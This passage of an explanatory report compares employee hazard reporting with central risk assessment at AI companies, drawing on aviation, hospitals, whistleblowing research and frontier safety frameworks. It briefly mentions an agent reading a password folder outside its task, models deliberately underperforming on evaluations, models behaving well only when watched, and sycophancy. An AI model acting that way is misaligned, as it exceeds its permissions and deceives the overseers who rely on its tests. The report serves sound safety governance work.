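The minimum safety monitoring that Part 5 requires of airlines includes audits, incident investigations and "a confidential employee reporting system". Employees must be able to use this system to report hazards, concerns and incidents and to suggest improvements, "without concern of reprisal for reporting", according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

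The engineer's stray file reads would easily fit that description if she worked for an airline. The rule covers ordinary hazards as well as violations and catastrophes, so it is much broader than California's SB 53. A company can omit the equivalent control in ISO/IEC 42001 by recording a justification, but an airline cannot omit its reporting system that way. However, the rule does not require employees to use the system.

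### Whether hospital reporting makes patients safer

The people who designed medical reporting systems modelled on the ASRS hoped that hospitals would achieve what airlines had. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies published between 1999 and early 2014 to find out whether they did. Thirty-five of the studies looked at what reporting had changed, and eight compared it with other ways of finding problems.

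Many hospitals made changes because of reports, usually to procedures, guidelines or staff training. The reviewers found little evidence that patients did better afterward. They also found few changes that addressed the management problems that help cause errors, and almost no double-loop learning, in which an organization questions its underlying goals and assumptions.

Some of the individual results were encouraging:

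| Where | What changed after reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital dispensing medicines | Two people check each one | Errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year |
| Cancer radiotherapy, Chicago | Checklists and a pause before treatment | Fewer treatments of the wrong patient or site, or at the wrong dose |
| Anaesthesia, Australia | New guidelines for two problem areas | Significantly fewer adverse events in both |
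| Surgery, Johns Hopkins Hospital | Awards for reporting and preventing hazards | Improvements linked to 25 of 29 awards lasted |
| Secure hospital, Wales | More flexible staffing and group therapy | Significantly fewer reports of violence and self-harm over two years |

These studies are weak evidence that reporting caused the improvements. Many described what happened in one department, often without a comparison group. The reviewers chose studies for their relevance and did not screen them for quality. At Johns Hopkins, other safety projects were running at the same time. In Wales, the outcome was measured by counting reports, and that count would also have fallen if staff had grown tired of filing them. Other hospitals introduced new policies but never checked whether they worked.

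Comparisons of staff reports with other methods had mixed results. In an Australian intensive care unit, staff reports revealed more preventable incidents than a review of medical records did, gave more context and took fewer resources. They also captured near misses and equipment problems missing from the records. But the records revealed infections and untreated pain that nobody had reported. In an English hospital, the records showed unplanned returns to the operating theatre and transfers to intensive care, none of which appeared in the reporting system.

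Reporting also takes a lot of staff time, which is wasted if a hospital doesn't use the reports. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that filling in the forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees in the UK's National Health Service (NHS).

The reviewers recommend defining clearly what counts as an incident, making reporting part of a wider safety programme, and letting clinical teams run the system instead of a central department. Doctors seem more willing to take part when their own department is in charge. An AI company could let engineering teams lead the search for causes and fixes, but it would need to send a copy of every report to the risk team, in case the team's manager is the problem.

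Later reviews give little reason to think hospitals have solved these problems. *Addressing patient safety hazards using critical incident reporting in hospitals* (Goekcimen, Schwendimann and Pfeiffer, 2023) found that reports in 41 studies mostly concerned medication and "active failures", or errors by people doing the work. This may help explain why so few reports lead to changes in management. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) lists under-reporting, lack of feedback and weak organisational learning as persistent difficulties.

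The poor results show that buying reporting software and telling staff to use it isn't enough. Reporting may still be useful, since many hospitals collected reports without doing much about them.

### Internal reports and later lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of internal reporting at companies, covers nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. It found that firms with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total.

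*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), published two years earlier by the same researchers, gives more detailed figures from a version of the study with just over 900 firms. It compares firms whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average firm and one that uses its system more heavily than five in six firms do.

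| After | Fewer pending lawsuits | Lower total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| Three years | 6.9% | 20.4% |

A firm that would otherwise have had 100 pending lawsuits would therefore have about 96 a year later. The difference is modest, but if reports mainly reflected how many problems a firm had, firms with more reports should have had more lawsuits, not fewer. Stubben and Welch think the reports gave managers a chance to deal with problems early. They found no sign that active internal systems led to more reports to regulators, which should reassure executives who fear that encouraging complaints will cause trouble outside the firm.

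The study can't show that reports prevented lawsuits. Firms that used their reporting systems heavily also tended to be older and more profitable, and among large firms, those with weak corporate governance used them less. A well-run firm may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as treating its staff better. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a firm can avoid one by compensating a victim privately without fixing the cause.

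The results may not apply well to technical hazards. Fox, who interviewed Welch about the study, notes that human resources matters were the largest category of reports. Someone who makes a harassment complaint usually knows that something is wrong, but the engineer had to recognise that the stray file reads were a problem.

Good field evidence on internal whistleblowing systems is rare, as *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out. The paper adds that a system can make a company appear to obey the rules when misconduct is common.

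### Why a count of reports is misleading

The number of reports depends on how many hazards exist and what share of them people report. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 hazards in a year and staff report 14 per cent of them, as in the 2012 hospital study. The company receives 140 reports. The next year it has 700 hazards, but staff trust the system more and report 28 per cent. The company now receives 196 reports, 40 per cent more than the year before, although hazards fell by 30 per cent.

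A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects reports from charter airlines and other operators. Its monthly total fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, while reports involving violations fell from six to none. The foundation's possible explanations include winter weather early in the year, better safety and less participation by employees (AIN, 2025). AIN leans towards less participation because other reporting programmes were still receiving plenty of reports.

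In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation called the year's decline an encouraging sign of effective safety work, but promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". It was more cautious in its *ACSF ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026), concluding that its data could direct attention to where risk was concentrated but not yet measure how much it had changed.

In a much larger test, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals, covering a decade in which the yearly total grew to more than a million. Hospitals' reporting rates did not track how many patients died or how patients rated their care, which suggests that the rates don't measure safety. Their correlation with a risk-adjusted death rate was −0.01.

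Reporting rates were higher in hospitals where staff said that their employer encouraged reporting, told them about resulting changes and kept reports confidential. Rates were lower where staff said that their employer punished people involved in incidents. These correlations were weak, at 0.26 or less. The hospital regulator was already looking at reporting rates, but Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use them to judge a hospital's safety.

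Raw counts also lack a denominator. *Incident reporting systems* cites this complaint from the patient safety researcher Kaveh Shojania. If one team reports 12 stray reads in 40,000 agent tasks and another reports six in 5,000, the second team has half as many reports but four times the rate. The higher rate might only mean that the second team reads its logs more carefully.

Setting a target for the number of reports makes that number less informative. If a company with 1,000 engineers requires two reports from each of them every quarter, it will get about 8,000 a year whatever they have seen. Many will be trivial, and someone will have to read them. Stubben and Welch say that many executive teams had the opposite "goal" of zero reports, in an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which supplied the data for their study. A company can easily reach zero by not telling staff that the reporting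 system exists.

### Better measures

A company can learn more from several measures that are hard to improve all at once without improving the system:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a person replies | Whether anyone reads new reports promptly | A quick reply may say nothing useful |
| Time to closure, including the age of open reports | Whether problems get stuck | Owners can close reports before fixing anything |
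| Share of reports that lead to a change | Whether the company acts on what it hears | Minor changes can inflate it |
| Repeat hazards | Whether fixes last | Staff may have stopped reporting them |
| Share of known hazards that staff had reported | How much the system misses | A small sample gives a rough estimate |
| Staff trust, from an anonymous survey | Whether people would use the system | The least trusting may not answer |

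Average time to closure can mislead if it counts only closed reports, because it leaves out neglected reports that are still open. If a company closes nine reports in two days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, its average is still two days.

The share of reports leading to a change depends heavily on what counts as a change. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3 per cent of hospital reports included written advice on preventing a repeat. *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* (Uibu, Põlluste and colleagues, 2023) found improvement actions in 83 per cent of 1,973 reports. That figure includes actions in the care of individual patients, as well as changes to equipment, general procedures and the organisation. An AI company should therefore count quick fixes, such as blocking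 one folder, separately from changes that prevent the same hazard elsewhere.

To estimate how much the system misses, the company could use the method investigators used in hospitals. It would check a random sample of agent logs for stray file reads, then look up how many of them staff had reported. If it found 20 and staff had reported three, the reporting rate would be about 15 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent, so the company would need a larger sample to tell whether the rate was improving.

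### What AI companies publish

AIWI recommends that companies publish figures on employee reports, including how many they receive and resolve, the outcomes, how satisfied reporters are and how often they appeal. It also suggests publishing surveys of whether staff know about and trust the system. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral published none of this when AIWI rated them in summer 2025.

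Some companies have since published or expanded their policies, but a policy doesn't show what happens to reports. The quarterly updates that SB 53 requires go to officers and directors, not to the public. Outsiders therefore have very little evidence of whether employee reporting works at AI companies, and the companies can't easily learn from one another's results.

Publishing only the number of reports could do more harm than good if journalists or investors treated a high number as a sign of danger, because companies would then have a reason to discourage reporting. Publishing the number with closure times, examples of changes and trust survey results would be better.

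### How far the comparison with other industries goes

Airlines and hospitals repeat similar tasks so often that they can find patterns across many events. Some of an AI company's work is also repetitive. Agents may carry out thousands of coding tasks a day, so a problem with file permissions will soon appear many times. But a company launches major models much less often. If it has launched ten without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 26 per cent per launch, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

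Seferian and colleagues explain that near-miss reporting is supposed to help with rare disasters because it assumes that minor and major events have the same causes. That seems plausible for a leaked password, since the same stray file read could start the leak whether or not anyone exploits it. It is less clear for the most severe AI risks, because a model that became dangerous by learning to hide its behaviour might leave few near misses to report.

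AI systems also change faster. The mountain near Dulles was a fixed hazard, so a warning about that approach could help pilots for years. A warning about one version of a model may be out of date after the next update, or the hazard may return in a different form. The SAFE Loop's three months of reporting could be too slow for such a system. An AI company can get more lasting value from a report by turning it into an automatic test. For example, it could give each new agent a task with access to a folder of fake passwords and check whether the agent opens the folder.

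Employees of AI companies also appear to have no neutral body, like NASA in aviation, that would take confidential reports from staff at every company, remove identifying details and warn the other companies. California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office can receive some reports, but they also enforce the law, and the FAA wanted to avoid combining those two roles. A neutral body would have trouble hiding which company a report came from, since there are only a few frontier developers and a description of an unusual tool might identify one.

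Without such a body, AI companies could fail to warn each other about hazards, as airlines did before the TWA crash. If the engineer's agent came from an outside supplier, other customers might be running it with the same permissions, and her company might warn only its own staff. Rivals have reason to keep quiet because a detailed report could expose trade secrets, embarrass the company or help someone sue it. But they could share a short description of the hazard and the fix without revealing how they train their models.

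AI companies have one advantage over hospitals and airlines. Their agents' logs record many hazards that nobody notices at the time, and software can search them far more cheaply than nurses can review medical charts. A company could use these logs to run its own trial, randomly choosing half its teams to receive training, quick investigations and feedback on every report, while the others keep the existing system. After six months, it could compare how often agents in the two groups opened files outside their tasks. Because the logs record this whether or not anyone reports it, the result wouldn't depend on how willing each team was to file reports.

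## How employee reporting compares with central risk assessment

Even if such a trial showed that better reporting makes agents safer, the company would still have to decide how much to rely on employee reports and how much on its central risk team. The two compete for money and managers' attention. Nobody appears to have compared them directly inside an AI company, so the table gives only a rough judgement.

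| Test | Employee reports | Central risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of unknown risks | Better for hazards that turn up in ordinary work | Better for dangers that appear only when somebody looks for them |
| Consistency of scoring | Poor, because people judge differently | Better, because every model takes the same tests |
| Speed | Minutes to file, but only after the hazard has appeared | Often weeks, but it can come before a launch |
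| Cost | A little of many people's time | A specialist team and its computing budget |
| Independence from commercial pressure | Mixed: many separate voices, but their jobs and shares depend on the company | Mixed: it depends on whom the team answers to |
| Authority to act | Little, unless staff can stop work | More, if test results can block a launch |
| Risks that build up across teams | Weak, because each person sees one part | Strong, if the team sees all the parts |

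The first row matters most, since a company can't score or fix a hazard that nobody has found.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the centre

The classic argument for relying on people throughout an organisation comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central planners lack much of the knowledge they need, because it concerns particular times and places and is scattered among the people there. A shipper, for example, may know which steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics don't solve the problem, because compiling them means grouping things that differ in ways that may matter.

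The engineer had this kind of knowledge. She knew that a particular agent had opened a particular folder on a Tuesday morning. A quarterly count of "agent incidents" would include her case but leave out the detail about the passwords.

However, Hayek wanted people to make decisions themselves, using prices as a guide to conditions elsewhere, rather than send everything they knew to a central board. His argument therefore favours letting the engineer narrow her agent's permissions over asking her to file a report. But she can't easily decide for the other teams, which may need the wider access, and a company has no internal price that would show how much they need it. Hayek also accepted that the "man on the spot" needs wider information, and that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge.

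### What central lists leave out

A central risk list covers only the risks someone thought to include. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, nine of the 12 frameworks scored 0 per cent for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. Most companies monitored two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new kinds of risk, but neither described a process for finding them.

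OpenAI used to have a workstream for adding new categories of risk. It was part of an early version of the company's Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

The zeros probably make the companies look worse than they are. The Future of Life Institute compared five developers' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice in late 2025. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI ran red-teaming and bug bounty programmes, which can expose unknown threats. Google DeepMind said it would keep checking for other areas of severe risk, and Meta held workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes. The Code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. But none of these methods gives ordinary staff a clear role. Anthropic comes closest, as it included internal discussions among its ways of choosing risk categories.

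Published lists of AI risks can help, though Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that they may look more complete than they are. Public incident databases often rely on voluntary reports and may favour events that attracted attention over those that were most likely or most severe. Ziosi and colleagues also find that many frontier developers concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to how people set it up, which is where the engineer's hazard mainly arose.

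### Cohere's central approach

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, described a mostly central approach in *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025). It identifies risks by studying how customers use its models, following public lists of AI vulnerabilities and attacks, and continuously monitoring its security controls. It then tests the models itself and brings in outsiders to try to break into them. The Chief Scientist decides whether a product is ready. Cohere pays outsiders who find security flaws, but the framework doesn't mention a way for its own staff to report hazards, though the company may have one internally.

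Cohere concentrates on risks "known, measurable, or observable today". It argues that research on more speculative dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons, is still too immature to rely on. That is a defensible priority for a company whose customers use its models to summarise CVs and write code, but it gives Cohere little reason to search for dangers nobody has yet described.

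The framework would partly cover the stray file reads. Its list of risks after release includes "excessive agency" and "sensitive information disclosure", which both fit the engineer's case well. But somebody still has to notice that a particular agent can open a particular folder. If a customer runs the model on its own private servers, Cohere can't see the customer's data, so the person who notices would probably have to work for the customer.

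Cohere considers a model safe enough to launch if its tests find no significant regression from earlier versions. A model could therefore launch with a hazard that the last version already had. Small declines could also add up if Cohere compared each model only with the one before. If ten versions in a row each scored 2 per cent lower than the last on a safety test, and Cohere didn't count that as significant, the tenth would score about 18 per cent below the original model.

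### Dangers that need a designed test

Staff reports have the opposite weakness. Even a thousand engineers who use a model to repair billing code won't learn that it could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, because they have no reason to ask.

To find such an ability, evaluators have to try hard to bring it out by giving the model suitable tools, letting it make many attempts and asking specialists to judge the results. They also have to consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming. This work takes skill and secure computers, and the company has to do it before release if it wants to keep the ability from people who would misuse it.

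A test designed to find out whether a model can do something dangerous is usually much better evidence than the impressions of people who use the model for something else. But a company can still test for the wrong things, as OpenAI did before it launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

### How good staff are at forecasting

Companies have tried to pool what their employees know by running prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a project finishes on time sells for 40 cents, the price implies about a 40 per cent chance that the project will finish on time.

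Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company. The markets were more accurate than the companies' experts at all three, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25 per cent. An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) shows that the 25 per cent was for forecasts of Ford's weekly car sales. Because the errors are squared, this corresponds to a typical error about 13 per cent smaller. The sample was small, and a market no better than the expert would have produced a difference like this about one time in ten. At the other two companies, experts had made the rival forecasts while setting up the markets, perhaps with less effort.

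Google's prediction markets mostly concerned its quarterly goals. In one case, the company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. Another executive acknowledged their pessimism and explained that Google had changed its plans. The company met the goal that quarter.

The markets were also biased, because Google employees were too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. Members of a project's team and their friends tended to bet on success, while other knowledgeable employees bet against them and pushed the price back towards a realistic level. When Google's share price rose by 2 per cent, the prices of contracts on good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, though the effect soon passed. The optimism bias largely disappeared over the period studied, as traders gained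 experience and the less skilled ones dropped out.

Ford's employees made a more persistent mistake in a market on possible new car features. They overrated features with only mixed support among staff, and hardly any of these did well enough with focus groups. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could follow this market for only about two weeks, so traders might have learned with more time. The error still shows that pooling opinions doesn't help much when most people are wrong in the same direction.

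An AI company could run a market on whether the head of agent tools would meet the 30-day deadline for new permissions. A falling price in the second week would have been a useful warning. But the market couldn't have revealed the stray file reads, because somebody has to think of a question before anyone can bet on it. Google also excluded some goals from its markets because they were too confidential, and an AI company would probably have to exclude questions about its most dangerous capabilities.

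### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic has used staff judgement in a central assessment of severe risk. Its February 2026 Risk Report covered the danger that its models could automate research, including AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

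METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 per cent. A heading also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards low answers.

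Five of the 16 initially chose something higher. After contacting those five to clarify their answers, Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) pointed out in its summary of the original review that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on worrying answers is risky even when everyone is polite, because the people who gave reassuring answers never have to defend them.

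The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all of them had clearly said no, up to 17 per cent of its staff could still have disagreed, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use. Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and letting respondents answer with any percentage. Those changes would make the survey more informative, but it would still be a weak substitute for a good test of what the model can do.

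### Consistency, speed and cost

A central team can put each new model through the same tests and compare the results. Employees' ratings vary much more, as the duplicate bug reports with different severities showed. But experts can also disagree about what a result means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

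Central assessment can be slow, especially when outsiders check it. METR officially began its review of the February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May, nine weeks later, while the public was already using the model. The engineer could log the stray file reads in ten minutes, but only after the agent had opened the folder. A central team can test an agent before anyone uses it. Staff reports are therefore faster except for hazards that the central team expects.

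Employee reporting costs more than it appears to, because the time people spend writing reports doesn't show up in any one budget. If staff file 1,000 reports a month and each takes 15 minutes to write, that adds up to 250 hours. The triage team in the earlier example needed only 29 hours to review the reports it flagged. A central team of five works about 800 hours a month and may also need expensive computing time. Reporting is still cheaper in this example, but the difference would be much smaller once the company investigated the reports properly.

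### Commercial pressure and the power to act

A central risk team usually answers to executives who want to launch the product. An internal auditor could check its work, but seven of the 12 frameworks in SaferAI's evaluation scored 0 per cent for internal audit. None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

Outside reviews are more independent, but the company still controls much of what the public sees. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. In November it let METR share its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that the information "could accelerate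 other AI developers". That may well be right, but the redactions mean readers have to take more of METR's judgement on trust.

Employees have commercial interests of their own, since many depend on the company for their career and some own shares in it. The effect of Google's share price on its prediction markets suggests that a company's fortunes can influence its employees' forecasts, perhaps without their noticing. The main advantage of staff reports is that they come from many people. An executive can pressure a risk team of five much more easily than a workforce of 1,000, at least if employees trust the protections they have when they report.

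Central assessments usually have more direct influence on decisions. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50 per cent for defining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. Such procedures cover bad test results but may not cover an engineer's report. But central teams often only advise, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does.

### Risks that build up across teams

Some risks are invisible to each team because they come from a combination of different teams' decisions. Suppose one team lets an agent read customer records, another lets it write emails, and a third lets it send them without approval. Each permission has a sensible purpose, but together they let the agent email customer records to strangers. An employee would have to know about all three permissions to see the problem, and most would know about only one.

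Accepted risks add up in the same way. If 20 teams each accept a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious data leak, and the leaks are independent, the company faces an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak a year, though each team owner would see only their own 1 per cent.

A central team could calculate it easily if every team sent in its figures. But SaferAI found that none of the 12 companies had a central function to coordinate all its AI risk management. NVIDIA scored highest, at 50 per cent, because it had risk management teams with the authority and expertise to intervene. A team that only tests models for dangerous capabilities would miss the combined email permissions, as the engineers did.

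### Estimating what both have missed

A company that uses both methods can use each one to measure what the other misses. Suppose staff log 60 hazards in a year, the central team finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The company then knows of 88 hazards (60 + 40 − 12).

Staff found 12 of the central team's 40 hazards, or 30 per cent. If they found the same share of all hazards, then their 60 reports are 30 per cent of the total, which must be about 200. The general formula is

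total = staff hazards × central hazards / hazards on both lists = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

About 112 hazards would therefore be missing from both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is rough because the two lists share only 12 hazards. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 135 to 350.

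The formula also assumes that the two channels find hazards independently and that no hazard is harder to find than another. In practice, both channels will tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. This invented example produces exactly the same lists:

| Kind of hazard | Real number | Found by staff | Found by central team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
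| Obscure | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The formula still gives 200, less than half the real number. The obvious hazards make up most of the overlap, so both channels look more thorough than they are. Hazards that neither channel can detect make the error worse. If a model behaved well whenever anyone was watching, staff and evaluators might never list the problem, and the estimate would stay the same however many such problems there were.

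The estimate can also be too high. Staff are good at noticing bad permissions and evaluators at finding dangerous capabilities, so their lists may overlap little because the two groups look in different places. Clerks may also miss that two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. Making a separate estimate for each kind of hazard helps, as does finalising both lists before either group sees the other's. Otherwise staff may report hazards they know the central team has already found, which would inflate the overlap.

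The individual entries are more useful than the total. The central team missed 48 of the hazards that staff reported. If 30 of those involve permissions, the team should start checking permissions. Staff missed 28 of the hazards that the central team found, and some of these could become examples in training. Others will be dangers that no ordinary employee could have noticed, so the company should keep paying specialists to look for such dangers.

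### Ways to combine them

Banks often ask each business unit to list its risks and rate its own safeguards, and then have a central risk department challenge the answers. Under this approach, an AI company's agent tools team would rate its controls on file access, and the risk team would ask to see the logs to check the rating. The people who know the system provide the detail, and the risk team applies the same scale to every team.

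This fails when the central risk team doesn't question the answers closely, because teams have reason to give themselves good marks and can copy last year's answers. A yearly exercise would also be too slow for agents that gain new abilities every few months. Staff reports give the risk team something to check the answers against. If the agent tools team rates its permissions as "effective" in a year when six people reported agents reading files they shouldn't have, the risk team can ask about that rating first.

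Structured interviews suit hazards that people have seen but not recognised. Ziosi and colleagues describe the hazard and operability study, in which a group goes through a system part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For the engineer's agent, the group might ask what would happen if the agent had more access than its task needed, or if there were no log. The method works best on systems with clear boundaries. A general-purpose agent can do so many things that the group would have to choose which ones to discuss, and could easily leave out the one that matters.

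Interviews reach few people, so the risk team should choose employees who work close to the hazards, such as those who read agent logs or handle complaints. If the team follows up on their answers, it should question the reassuring ones as well as the alarming ones, which Anthropic did not do in its survey.

Staff reports can also trigger new central tests. A company might require the risk team to write a test, or record why it won't, whenever three people report a behaviour that no existing test covers. Meta has part of such a process, as it commits to designing new assessments when its work with experts identifies new threats. SaferAI gave it 75 per cent for feeding new risks back into its assessments, but criticised it for starting this process only when a model could enable a complete threat scenario. Staff reports would trigger the process on less evidence, because most employees will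 never see anything close to a complete scenario.

If the risk team acted only after three reports, it would miss a hazard that only one person had noticed, so it should be free to act on a single report. But tests pile up, since five new ones a month would make 60 a year, and somebody would have to retire those that no longer find anything. A new test can also be too narrow. For example, an agent might pass the test by leaving a folder called "passwords" alone, but still open one called "billing backup" that contains the same file.

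Before relying on a new test, the risk team should run it on the version of the agent that the engineer used. If that version passes, the test doesn't reproduce what she saw, and the team should ask her what is missing.
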